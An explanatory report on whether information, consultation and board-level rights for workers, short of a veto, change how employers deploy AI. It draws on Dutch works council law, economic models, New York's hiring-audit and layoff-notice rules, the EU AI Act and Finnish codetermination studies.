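# Does giving workers a say without a veto change how AI is deployed?

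## Information, consultation and veto: what the rights are and how they could change a deployment

Worker voice is the influence that employees have, usually through elected representatives, on their employer's decisions about work. Many countries guarantee some of this influence by law. An employer who plans to introduce new technology may have to tell the workforce, ask its opinion or, in a few countries, obtain its agreement. Legislators wrote most of these rules for machinery, computers and plant closures, but the rules now also apply to artificial intelligence (AI), such as software that drafts replies to customers, ranks job applicants, plans shifts or scores staff.

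Under an information right, the employer must tell workers or their representatives about a plan but need not hear their view. Under a consultation right, the employer must hear the representatives' opinion before deciding but may decide against it. Under a veto, or approval right, the employer cannot proceed until the representatives agree or an arbitrator or court approves the plan instead. Germany, for instance, gives workers' representatives a veto over technology that can monitor staff. Some countries also reserve seats on company boards for employees, usually a minority, so the other directors can outvote them. "Voice without veto" covers information rights, consultation rights and minority board seats.

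Whether a say without a veto changes anything depends on which of five deployment outcomes one looks at. Suppose a company wants software that transcribes calls in its call centre and scores each agent. Staff objections might affect whether the company introduces the system, when it does so and which product it picks. They might also affect the terms of use, such as whether a manager may dismiss someone over a low score, and who gets the gains, since the minutes saved could go into longer breaks, higher pay or fewer jobs. A right can change one of these outcomes and leave the rest alone. If representatives win a ban on individual scores, they have changed the terms of use, but the company may still cut as many jobs as it had planned.

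### Three rights in one Dutch statute

The Netherlands has all three rights in a single law, the *Works Councils Act*. The details that follow come from the English translation (2024) published by the Social and Economic Council (SER), in which Dutch employers, unions and independent experts advise the government. An employer with at least 50 staff must set up a works council, which employees elect from among themselves and which is legally distinct from a trade union.

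The council has a broad right to information. At least twice a year, the employer must discuss the general running of the business with the council and announce any decisions under consideration on which the council has a right to advise or consent. The employer must also give the council, on request, any information it reasonably needs for its work.

Article 25 adds a consultation right, the right to advise on listed major decisions, including "the introduction or alteration of an important technological provision". The employer must submit the proposal in writing while the advice can still significantly affect the outcome, and must include the reasons for it, the expected consequences for staff and the measures planned in response. The employer and the council must meet at least once before the council gives its advice. If the employer departs from that advice, it must explain why and wait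 one month before carrying out the decision. The waiting period does not apply if the employer follows the advice.

That month gives the council time to appeal to the Enterprise Section, a specialised chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. The council must show that an employer who balanced everyone's interests fairly could not have reached that decision, so showing that another decision would have been better is not enough. If the council wins, the judges may order the employer to withdraw the decision or forbid steps to implement it, and they can impose provisional measures while the case runs. They may not infringe rights that outsiders have already acquired, so a signed contract with a software supplier could survive a successful appeal. Litigation costs the council little because the employer pays reasonable legal costs that the council announces in advance, and no court may order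 the council to pay the other side's costs.

Article 27 gives the council a veto. The employer needs the council's consent for rules on handling staff's personal data, and for rules on measures "aimed at or suitable for" monitoring attendance, behaviour or performance. The word "suitable" matters for AI because a writing assistant that logs how fast each employee works is suitable for monitoring, even if the employer bought it for another purpose. The employer also needs consent for policies on appraisal, promotion, dismissal and pay systems, all of which it might partly automate. Consent is not required where a collective agreement already settles the matter.

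If the council refuses consent, the employer can ask a local judge for permission, which the judge may grant only if the refusal is unreasonable or if important organisational, economic or social reasons require the decision. If the employer goes ahead with neither consent nor permission, the decision is invalid, provided that the council objects in writing within a month. The employer therefore has to go to court before it can start the rollout. When an employer rejects the council's advice, by contrast, the council has to go to court, and the rollout proceeds after a month unless judges step in.

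A dispute over home working shows how the second rule applies. The machinery maker Caterpillar ended home working without asking for consent, arguing that it needed none. The judge disagreed, reasoning that where people work affects how they work, and barred the company from carrying out the decision until the council consented or a court gave permission, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Right to work from home confirmed by court* (2025). The case did not involve AI, but an employer who installed monitoring software without consent would be subject to the same article and remedy.

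Many AI systems fall under both articles, according to the law-firm alliance GGI. The employer must seek the council's advice before introducing a big new technology, and its consent before using that technology to monitor or evaluate people. *AI in medezeggenschap* (2025), a presentation for council members by the Dutch union federation FNV, adds the supporting rights to training, to outside experts and to consult the workforce. These rights are less dramatic than a veto, but they help a council understand what a system does, which it needs to do before it can say much about it.

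In practice, many Dutch AI projects start without anyone asking or even informing the works council, according to GGI, which gives no count. The SER likewise reported in an undated paper that employers do not always involve councils effectively in technology decisions, and sometimes involve them too late. Still, in SBI Formaat's survey of works council members, *Rapportage enquete 2025* (2026), 21% expected a formal request for advice on an important technology within six months. The question covered technology in general, not just AI.

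One problem is that the right to advise begins with a proposed decision on something "important", and AI often comes into use without one. SER's *AI en werk* describes how the works council of the city of Eindhoven set up a technology committee, partly because the use of AI there was growing in an uncontrolled way. One of the committee's aims for 2025 was to establish which AI plans require advice or consent. It is less clear whether the law needs to change. An SER committee warned in a letter to the responsible minister (SER, 2026) that the Act does not yet secure a proper place for AI, and suggested a right to information about high-risk systems. But it also acknowledged that nobody has shown the present wording of the two articles to be too narrow, and that most current topics fit under it.

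### What each right should do in theory

The standard economic account of works councils is Freeman and Lazear's *An Economic Analysis of Works Councils* (1995), which models information, consultation and veto separately and draws on interviews with managers in Europe. Its examples concern the pace of work and plants at risk of closing, so applying it to AI means extending it to a case it doesn't cover.

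In their model of information, workers distrust what management tells them. Staff prefer a normal pace of work but would rather work fast than see the firm close. Management knows whether times are good or bad, and has a reason to claim they are bad either way. Suppose, for illustration, that a normal pace is worth 10 to a worker, a fast pace 6 and losing the job 2. Workers who cannot believe management must choose one pace for good and bad times alike, and they do better to insist on the normal pace if times are good more than half the time. If a firm prospers four years in five, it therefore closes in the fifth, although its staff would have agreed to speed up had they known the truth. Verified information prevents that closure. Workers also learn from it when times are good and a fast pace is unnecessary, which costs the employer money, so employers left to themselves disclose less than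 would be best for both sides together.

An employer who says that competitors' AI leaves no alternative is in much the same position. Staff who can check the claim may accept a system they would otherwise resist. In this model, information changes how workers respond, and the employer's plan changes only if management expects that response and adjusts to it.

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two ways people respond to an organisation that is getting worse. They can leave it (exit) or try to change it from within (voice), and loyalty makes them slower to leave. Exit can weaken voice, because people who have left no longer complain. The political theorist Brian Barry objected that people need not choose between the two. This matters for consultation because advice from nurses whom a hospital cannot replace carries an implied threat of resignation, while the same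 advice from workers with few other jobs to go to carries much less of one.

Freeman and Lazear argue that consultation can also produce a better plan. They compare it to a huddle in American football, in which players stop to agree on the next move while the clock runs. Suppose a team that talks has time for one attempt with a 50% chance of success, while a team that doesn't talk has time for two, each with a 29% chance. The second team succeeds at least once 49.6% of the time, so talking is slightly better. The comparison depends on whether each side knows something relevant that the other does not, and on how much time the talking takes. Nearly every manager in the interviews named delay as a major drawback of consultation. For AI, the first condition often looks easy to meet, since the people who answer the calls know which questions a script never covers. But they may keep this knowledge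 to themselves if they expect management to use it against them. Freeman and Lazear argue that workers share such knowledge more freely when they have some control over its use.

A veto gives workers bargaining power. Freeman and Lazear expected workers with rights over job security to take a longer view and invest more in skills specific to the firm. They also called a veto over working hours a powerful chip in bargaining over money, and reported German cases in which councils traded such legal rights for wages or benefits above the industry agreement. A veto over monitoring software could therefore raise pay without changing the software, and a study that checked only whether the system went live would miss this effect.

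Even if councils make firms work better, there is a reason for the law to be involved: a council's power affects how the gains are divided as well as their size. Suppose a weak council raises the joint gains of firm and workers to 110 and gives workers a fifth of them, leaving the firm 88. A stronger one raises the total to 120 and gives workers 30%, leaving the firm 84. The firm prefers the weak council, although the strong one creates more. In Freeman and Lazear's model, joint gains R first rise and then fall as the council's power x grows, while the workers' share τ keeps rising. The firm maximises (1 − τ)R, so it prefers a level of power at which R is still rising. Workers maximise τR, so they prefer a level beyond the peak. Freeman and Lazear conclude that the best level overall lies between the two, but they do not say where, and the model does not show whether it falls short of a veto.

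### How advice can move an employer who is free to ignore it

There are four plausible routes from an opinion to a changed decision: new facts, delay, publicity and worker acceptance.

The least confrontational of these ways to change a deployment is to give the employer new facts. Suppose the works council points out that the scoring software marks down agents who handle the hardest complaints. The employer didn't know this, and changes the plan because it now wants something different. This works only if the advice comes early enough, which is the reason for the Dutch rule on timing.

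Delay can influence an employer even when consultation has taught it nothing new. In the Netherlands, the one-month wait applies only if the employer's decision departs from the works council's advice, so the employer can avoid the wait by following the advice. In France, courts can suspend the use of a system until the employer completes the required consultation.

Publicity also puts pressure on the employer, through customers, journalists, politicians or its own staff. Dutch law limits such publicity because works council members must keep business secrets and the employer can require confidentiality on other matters, though a judge may lift an unreasonable restriction.

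*AI and Work* (2025), by the Dutch advisory body SER, argues that people who distrust an AI application, or lack the will or skill to use it, may use it badly or not at all, which would reduce the expected productivity gains. SER therefore recommends involving employees more, and earlier, than the participation rules require. This is SER's considered view, not a measurement, and the argument is weaker for software that staff cannot avoid, such as a program that assigns their shifts.

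### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. An employer can introduce version A of a system or version B, which includes safeguards for staff. The safeguards may be cheap or expensive. Introducing neither version is worth zero to everyone.

| Version | Worth to employer | Cost to workers | Joint gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A, no safeguards | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| B, cheap safeguards | 90 | 10 | 80 |
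| B, dear safeguards | 70 | 5 | 65 |

When safeguards are cheap, a right to be consulted can change the deployment without a veto. Deployment A is worth 100 to the employer. Deployment B, which has the safeguards, is worth 90 to the employer but 20 more than A to the employer and workers combined. An employer who decides alone picks A. If the workers have a right to be consulted and would contest A, causing a delay that costs the employer 15, A is worth only 85 and the employer picks B. An employer who foresees the dispute will propose B at the outset, so there is no delay, and records of disputes or rejected advice won't show the workers' influence.

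The employer's choice depends on the length of the delay. If the 100 comes in evenly over one year and the employer cannot make up lost time, a one-month wait costs about 8. That is less than the 10 that the safeguards cost, so the employer waits and then deploys A. A two-month wait costs about 17, so the employer chooses B. The other routes depend on the same comparison. If staff distrust A enough to use it for only 85% of what it could do, it is again worth 85 and the employer again prefers B. Pressure does not always improve the outcome. If the safeguards had spared workers only 5 while costing the employer 10, the same delay would have pushed the employer into B even though it had the smaller joint gain.

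If the safeguards are expensive, B is worth 70 to the employer. A is still worth 85 after the delay, so the employer goes ahead with A and the workers lose 40. Advice fails to change the employer's choice, although B is still slightly better for the two sides combined.

A veto with compensation succeeds, because the employer's best offer is then B plus a payment. Workers will not consent to A for less than 40, which leaves the employer at most 60. They will accept B for anything above 5, which leaves the employer up to 65. Without a payment, workers would refuse both versions, because both leave them worse off than no system at all.

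The veto also adds a risk that the two sides reach no deal. Any payment between 5 and 70 makes both better off than no rollout, but they may well disagree over the amount. If they can't agree, the rollout doesn't happen and they lose a joint gain of 65. Workers lose less from this than the employer does, because they avoid the cost of A, and this gives them a reason to hold out. In the expensive case, a veto raises the joint gain from 60 to 65 with a deal but reduces it to zero without one, so it raises the average joint gain only if the two sides agree more than 92% of the time. In the cheap case, consultation had already secured B, so a veto would mostly have added the risk of deadlock.

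That arithmetic treats the employer's gain and the workers' loss as interchangeable. A reader who cares more about the workers' loss of 40 will want the veto at much lower odds. A court that can replace consent, as in the Netherlands, also limits the damage from a veto, because the employer can apply to it when talks fail.

### Could worker power deter the investment itself?

The example assumes that the employer will propose a system. The economist Paul Grout gave the classic reason to doubt this in *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts* (1984). He showed that if a union has any power and the two sides cannot make binding contracts in advance, the firm invests less than it would if they could. Once the firm has spent the money, the union can bargain for a share of the return, and the firm foresees this and spends less. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

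Suppose a firm buys a machine for 100 that it could resell for 40. Because the firm can get 40 by reselling, it and the union bargain only over what the machine earns above that. If they bargain as equals, the firm gets 40 plus half the rest, so the machine must earn 160 for the firm to recover its 100. The firm will therefore pass up every project that earns between 100 and 160. A more powerful union raises that threshold further, and in Grout's model, union power beyond a certain level leaves the union itself worse off.

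The risk of hold-up depends on the gap between an investment's purchase price and its resale value. An employer that can cancel an AI subscription next month has little at risk, but it cannot recover a year spent connecting the system to the company's records. Hold-up also depends on workers' bargaining power over the returns. A council that can only advise has little of that power, so hold-up is mainly an argument against vetoes and strong unions. It counts against consultation only to the extent that the council can use delay to win concessions.

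In theory, worker representatives could also hasten automation by pushing up wages and making labour more expensive, as *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) explains. The paper describes the evidence on hold-up as mixed, with several studies linking unions to lower investment and others finding no such effect. If both effects are real, the rate of adoption alone does not show whether workers got what they wanted.

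### Separating cause from coincidence

Surveys that compare workplaces with and without worker representatives at a single point in time are weak evidence of whether representatives affect deployment. Large firms are more likely both to have a works council and to buy new software, so the two would be correlated even if councils had no effect. Planned automation can also lead to representation, when staff elect representatives because they have heard it is coming.

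Comparisons between countries have a similar weakness. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021) reviews research on worker representation in the governance and management of firms and finds zero or small positive effects. Its explanations include that countries with codetermination laws already have a great deal of informal worker voice, and that the laws give workers little authority.

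Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in a group that a law affects with the change in a group that it does not. If the share of firms using AI rises by 12 percentage points where a new duty to consult applies and by 8 points where it does not, the estimated effect of the duty is 4 points. The estimate is sound only if the share would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the duty.

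Regression discontinuity compares firms just above and just below the size at which a legal right begins. Belloc and colleagues used an Italian rule that lets workers set up a representative body in firms with more than 15 employees. Firms with 15 and 16 employees should otherwise be much alike, so a jump in technology purchases at that threshold is evidence that representation caused it, unless another law starts at the same size. The result applies only to firms near the threshold and may not hold for much larger ones, such as a bank with 50,000 employees.

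## Rights only to be told: New York's hiring and layoff notices and the EU AI Act

New York City requires employers to tell applicants and candidates for promotion when certain software will assess them. New York State asks employers planning large layoffs whether automation is a cause. The EU AI Act includes a similar right to be told, but it does not apply yet. None of these rules requires an employer to consider a reply.

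### How Local Law 144 works

New York's city council passed its law on hiring software in November 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if the employer uses the result to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The law does not cover software that plans shifts, monitors staff or picks people for dismissal.

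The city's rules define "substantially assist" narrowly. The law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. For example, the law applies if a score counts for 40% of a decision and the interview and work experience count for 30% each, but not if the interview also counts for 40%. The employer decides for itself whether the law applies and need not report that decision to anyone.

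An employer that considers itself covered must have an independent bias audit no more than a year old and publish a summary on its website. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, or how often it scores them above the median. In the city's own example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%). Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an "impact ratio" of 0.84. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, under the four-fifths rule of thumb, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the guidance for employers from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, confirms that the law requires no particular action whatever the audit finds, though other laws still prohibit discrimination.

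The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. One general notice on the company's careers page meets this requirement, and ten business days after posting it, the employer can use the tool for any vacancy, including those it advertises later. For promotions, the employer can give notice in a written staff policy. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer need not provide one unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability.

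A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones between $500 and $1,500, with each day of unlawful use counting separately.

### What employers disclosed

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, asked 155 students to look for these disclosures in October and November 2023. The students searched as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Of the 267 advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or shops. The students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sends only to applicants.

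The 95% of these employers that posted no audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no posted audit may use no such software, may have decided that its software falls outside the definition, or may be withholding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or owed nothing. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

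One employer replied that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York City jobs, to comply with the law. This is the study's only direct report of a changed deployment, and the change is a large one. But it is one company's account of itself. It also doesn't show that having to tell candidates caused the change, because the same law requires an audit, which costs money and may produce embarrassing numbers.

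A later, wider search by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), reported in *Auditing the Audits*, found more audits, though still not many. They collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports and covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. None dealt only with promotion, so the published record is far more about job applicants than current employees. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. A missing successor is more suspicious than an employer never publishing an audit, because someone had already treated the tool as covered by the law, though some employers may have stopped using the software.

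The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had checked the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the agency.

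Enforcement may be getting stricter. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has a new commissioner, more money and more staff, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. But the department's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists no planned change to the definition of a covered tool, so employers will probably keep deciding for themselves whether the law applies.

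### The question nobody answers yes

In March 2025, New York State's Department of Labor added a question about automation to the form that employers must file before a large layoff, usually 90 days ahead. As Gutstein and Uddin (2025) explain in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, employers must indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the job losses. Those who tick the box must then name the technology they introduced, such as AI or robots.

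The National Law Review reported that after a little more than a year, over 160 companies had filed notices and none had ticked the box. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reported in December 2026 that no notice had cited AI, but gave no newer count.

Chance is unlikely to explain why none of the 160 companies ticked the box. If each had a 2% probability of ticking it, the probability that none would do so is about 4%. Across the United States, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of all cuts. The comparison is loose because the national figure counts jobs, not companies, and relies on the reasons that employers give. Much of the New York count also dates from 2025, when fewer employers blamed AI. Still, it would be surprising if automation had contributed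 to none of the layoffs at 160 companies.

The wording is loose enough that a company that introduces a chatbot, loses a large customer and then cuts 300 support jobs can honestly blame the lost customer. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, thought that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". In Freeman and Lazear's model, information helps workers because they can believe it. Nobody verifies these answers, so workers learn very little from even a truthful "no".

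The notice also comes too late to influence the deployment, because the employer has usually chosen the technology and decided on the cuts before filing it. An accurate answer could still help a union bargain over severance pay or help the state count the jobs lost.

Legislators have responded by asking for more disclosure. In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report annually on AI's effects, even if they lay no one off, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In late August, its sponsor was still urging the governor to sign it. Starting in July 2027, California will require layoff notices to disclose when AI or other automation caused the cuts. The law leaves existing penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. If employers still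 decide whether AI caused a layoff, California may also receive notices that don't mention it.

### Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act

The European rule applies earlier in the process and also covers workers' representatives. Under Article 26(7) of the AI Act, an employer must inform them and the affected workers before putting a high-risk AI system into use at the workplace. In employment, "high-risk" includes tools for recruitment, performance evaluation, task allocation, monitoring, promotion and dismissal, according to DLA Piper's *The Digital AI Omnibus* (2026). A program that only drafts replies to customers would normally fall outside this list, but the duty would apply if the employer also used it to rate the staff who send the replies.

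The employer only has to tell workers that the system will be used on them. The article sets no minimum period between the notice and the launch, so telling workers the day before could satisfy its wording. A works council would have to rely on another right to get more time.

This duty was due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed it. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) reports that the European Parliament and the Council adopted new dates in June 2026, which are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Most software for hiring or scoring staff is stand-alone, so the earlier date usually applies. Cuatrecasas' *The Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the duty to inform workers and their representatives is among the postponed obligations, so there is no compliance record to examine.

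Germany's main employers' association, the BDA, wants to abolish the Article 26(7) duty before it starts. Its *AI at work* (2026) argues that the duty duplicates an existing EU directive that already requires employers to inform employees. This is a reasonable point for a German company with an active works council, which has a veto over monitoring technology anyway. It is less persuasive where the older rights depend on the size of a decision. Dutch councils often miss AI because it arrives without a formal decision on anything "important", whereas Article 26(7) depends on what the system does, no matter how little it costs. Workers with no representatives would also gain something, though they would learn roughly what a New York applicant does, that the software exists.

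### Does disclosure work through reputation?

Supporters of disclosure dispute the complaint that information alone gives workers no power. They argue that employers will choose better AI systems if outsiders can see how they use AI, because they will want to look good. Wright and colleagues describe this as the reasoning behind Local Law 144: informed applicants avoid biased tools, so employers and software vendors have a reason to make the tools fairer.

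For that to happen, applicants have to find the disclosure, understand it and have somewhere better to apply, and the employer has to care about losing them. Wright and colleagues' students often failed to find the disclosure, after clicking through an average of 17 pages in search of a notice and 19 in search of an audit. None of the 13 distinct audit reports they found had enough explanation to guide an applicant's decision. Applicants also couldn't learn whether the human recruiters were any less biased than the software. In Hirschman's terms, job seekers can only use exit, and a company with 500 applicants for one post will barely notice if ten of them stay away.

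Journalists and lawyers are a more plausible audience, but the prospect of their attention also gives employers a reason to hide bad results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a poor audit makes a $5 million discrimination case 5 percentage points more likely. Publication then costs the employer $250,000 on average. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for a year of non-compliance at $547,500, so withholding the audit is cheaper unless the employer thinks it has more than a 46% chance of paying the full fine. Given the enforcement the Comptroller described, few employers would have thought the chance was that high.

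There is some evidence of such hiding. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for audits and then chosen not to publish them. Still, a good number of employers evidently did publish unflattering results, since 53% of the audits in Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection contained at least one ratio below 0.8. That share is not directly comparable with Wright and colleagues' figure, because one audit contains many ratios. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

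Even a published ratio may be too uncertain to embarrass an employer. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. The city's example leaves out 250 such applicants. If all 250 were Black, the impact ratio for Black applicants would fall from 0.84 to 0.51 if the tool had rejected them all, and rise to 1.27 if it had selected them all. Neither extreme is likely, as the researchers acknowledge about their own version of this calculation, but an employer can still claim that the true ratio is acceptable.

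Embarrassment does not fully explain the layoff forms either, because many American companies name AI openly when they announce job cuts. An employer may want to tell investors that it is automating but see no benefit in ticking a box for the state. On this evidence, the reputational argument is weak. The case of the employer that withdrew its tools from New York City hiring suggests that disclosure duties work more simply, by making a system more troublesome to use. Some employers will decide that it isn't worth the trouble, which could remove good tools as easily as bad ones.

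### Three ways a right to be told can fail

Notice requirements can fail in different ways, which need different remedies. If an employer gives no notice, the remedy is inspections. If the people who receive notice can do nothing with it, workers need further rights. If people act on the notice but the employer carries on as before, the remedy is some power to stop or delay the employer.

The evidence from New York rarely shows whether an employer failed to give a required notice. An audit may be missing, or a box unticked, because the employer is breaking the rules or because it has nothing to disclose. The 12 audit reports with no traceable successor hint at violations, but only an inspector who can see which software a company uses, and how much weight the company gives its score, could settle such cases.

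There is much better evidence that people could not act on what employers did disclose, and it does not require guessing what employers concealed. Researchers watched trained students fail to find the documents, read the reports and found them unusable, and confirmed that applicants have no general right to another selection process. The Comptroller's staff later found that most test calls about hiring tools were misdirected.

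No one yet knows whether employers would ignore people who did act. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints to the city agency when they published in 2024, so there was no response to study. A difference-in-differences study could compare hiring for New York City jobs with hiring elsewhere, before and after July 2023, but researchers would need to know which employers used the software, and employers don't have to say. The AI Act may eventually allow a better test. From December 2027, employers will have to give the same notice in workplaces whose representatives can demand consultation and in workplaces with no representatives. If deployments change only where there are representatives, and researchers can account for the other differences between those workplaces, that would suggest that the notice matters mainly to people who have another right to use with it.

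## Workers on boards and advisory councils: Finland, Germany and Norway

A worker who sits on a company's board or management team hears about plans directly from the people who make them and can object in person. The other members can still outvote the worker, or there may be no vote. Economists have studied such seats in Finland, Germany and Norway with methods that identify cause and effect much more reliably than the New York evidence can. None of these studies concerns AI, and their main estimates use data from before 2015, so any lesson for AI is an extrapolation.

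### Finland's 1991 law

Finnish workers gained the right to a voice at board level in 1991, long after workers in the neighbouring Nordic countries. They already had shop stewards with some rights to information and consultation. A committee of government, unions and employers had agreed in 1987 that workers should have a right to a voice at board level. Employers wanted each firm to choose its own arrangement, while the unions and the government wanted the law to prescribe one. Parliament passed a compromise in 1990.

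The law covers firms with at least 150 employees. The firm and its staff may negotiate any form of representation. If they cannot agree, and at least two of the three employee groups (manual, non-manual and managerial) still want representation, workers can elect representatives to 20% of the seats on the board of directors, the supervisory board or the management group, whichever the firm chooses. These representatives have no say over who manages the firm or what managers earn, and they take no part in wage setting or strikes.

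Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2025), in *Voice at Work*, treat this as a nearly pure case of voice without formal power. They describe an advisory council as the usual result of the negotiations, but in a March 1992 survey, 70% of firms with representation had workers on the management team and only 17% had them on another body such as an advisory committee, with some firms using several bodies. This difference hardly affects workers' formal power, because their representatives on management teams almost never had a vote.

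In the same survey, 62% of firms with 150 to 199 employees already had representation and another 19% planned it. About 30% had probably had it before the law, so the reform raised the share by roughly 50 percentage points, including the firms that were still planning it.

Representatives do not claim much influence. One said in an interview that "everything comes already decided". The three economists and a Finnish union surveyed 111 of them in 2020, with a response rate of 20%. Fewer than 5% thought they could affect strategic decisions about production, outsourcing or investment, which would include most large AI purchases. Between 25% and 40% thought they could influence working conditions, staff wellbeing or cooperation with management.

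### Higher output and fewer lost jobs

Harju and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design to compare firms that had 150 to 250 employees in 1988 with firms that had 50 to 149, tracking both groups until 1997. The two groups had followed parallel trends before the law.

Some firms grew or shrank across the threshold after 1988. By 1991, 64% of the larger group and 5% of the smaller group had 150 or more employees. The raw difference between the groups therefore understates the law's effect on covered firms. If the law raises output by 14% in covered firms, and coverage is 50 points higher in one group, the groups will differ by only 7%. A second method, called instrumental variables, corrects for this by dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in coverage.

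The estimates below, with standard errors in brackets, come from the full draft that Harju, Jäger and Schoefer circulated in 2024. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Outcome | Difference between groups | Effect on covered firms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Output per worker (log) | 0.067 (0.031) | 0.132 (0.062) |
| Share leaving for no job | −0.022 (0.007) | −0.057 (0.019) |
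| Share leaving for another job | −0.007 (0.010) | −0.018 (0.026) |
| Average wage (log) | 0.024 (0.012) | 0.063 (0.031) |
| Capital per worker (log) | 0.035 (0.048) | 0.070 (0.097) |
| Labour's share of value added | −0.022 (0.014) | −0.044 (0.028) |

Output per worker (measured as value added) rose by about 7% on the first method and 14% on the second. The uncertainty is large, since the first figure is compatible with anything from under 1% to about 14%. The true effect may be towards the low end, because only about half of the covered firms gained representation as a result of the law. If the whole effect came from those firms, their output per worker would have risen by about 30%, which is hard to believe of a reform that mostly let employees attend meetings. The researchers advise against this calculation, because the prospect of the fallback may change how a firm treats its staff even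 if nobody takes a seat.

The result on job losses is firmer. The share of workers who left a firm each year without promptly starting another job fell by 2.2 percentage points, or 14% of its earlier level in the larger firms. This share is a proxy for layoffs. The result holds without workers over 55, many of whom were retiring. Unlike the productivity result, it also remains statistically significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested.

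Both results appear clearly only when the researchers compare each firm with its own past. This choice is defensible, because many firms closed in these years and closures change the average of those that remain. Without it, however, the fall in job losses shrinks to 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.8, and the productivity gain is no longer significant either.

Hirschman's theory predicts that workers with more voice will quit less. The Finnish data do not support this, since the share moving to another job hardly changed. The draft also reported a small rise in how good workers thought their jobs were, but the published version's abstract does not mention it.

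Workers seem to have received some of the gains, but not a larger share of them. Average wages rose by about 2%, with most of the increase going to the lower-paid. Output per worker rose by more, so labour's share of value added fell slightly if it changed at all. Profit margins did not change. Representatives who help make a firm more productive with AI may therefore not win workers a larger share of the proceeds, particularly when the law keeps them out of wage setting.

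### What a recession can and cannot teach about AI

Finland was in a deep recession for much of this period. Its trade with the Soviet Union collapsed, and unemployment rose from 3.5% to about 16.5%. The researchers allow for each industry's path through the recession, so it does not obviously explain the difference between the two groups. But it limits where the result applies, and the published version links the fall in involuntary separations to the recession. High unemployment may also have hidden an effect on quits, because few people leave a job voluntarily when other jobs are scarce.

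The pattern resembles Freeman and Lazear's model, in which workers who can see that times really are bad agree to work faster, and the firm survives. Output per worker rose, fewer people lost their jobs, and the larger firms became 3.7 percentage points more likely to survive, though that last estimate is only marginally significant. But nobody measured the pace of work. Workers do not appear to have accepted lower pay in exchange for job security, since wages, if anything, rose.

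The argument for sharing bad news is weaker with AI. In 1991, orders had vanished and both sides stood to lose if a firm closed. A company that replaces its support staff with a chatbot may be thriving, and honest information will then confirm that it can manage without them. Representatives could still save jobs where the company has overestimated the software or overlooked other work the staff could do. But it would be a mistake to expect a seat at management meetings to reduce AI layoffs by 14%.

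The study also provides little evidence about technology, because it had no data on which systems firms bought, when they bought them or how they used them. The closest measure is capital per worker, which covers everything from buildings to patents. The estimate rules out a fall of more than about 6%, so the law probably did not deter much investment. But capital per worker would not change if a firm replaced a machine with a safer one at the same price.

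Employers did not behave as if the law were a burden. The researchers found no cluster of firms with just under 150 employees, as they would have if some firms had limited their headcount to avoid the law.

### The smaller reform of 2008

In 2008, Finland lowered the threshold for compulsory shop-floor representation from 30 employees to 20. These representatives have information and consultation rights, which let them delay a decision. In the newly covered firms, some of these rights were weaker, and employers had to provide information only on request. The reform is interesting for AI because it is closer to an ordinary consultation right than a board seat is.

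Harju and colleagues compared firms that had 20 to 29 employees in 2005 with slightly smaller and larger ones. Output per worker was 0.3% higher relative to the smaller firms and 0.2% higher relative to the larger ones, with standard errors of 1.2 and 1.7 points. Job losses, wages and capital per worker also barely changed. The researchers conclude that shop-floor representation on its own has limited effects.

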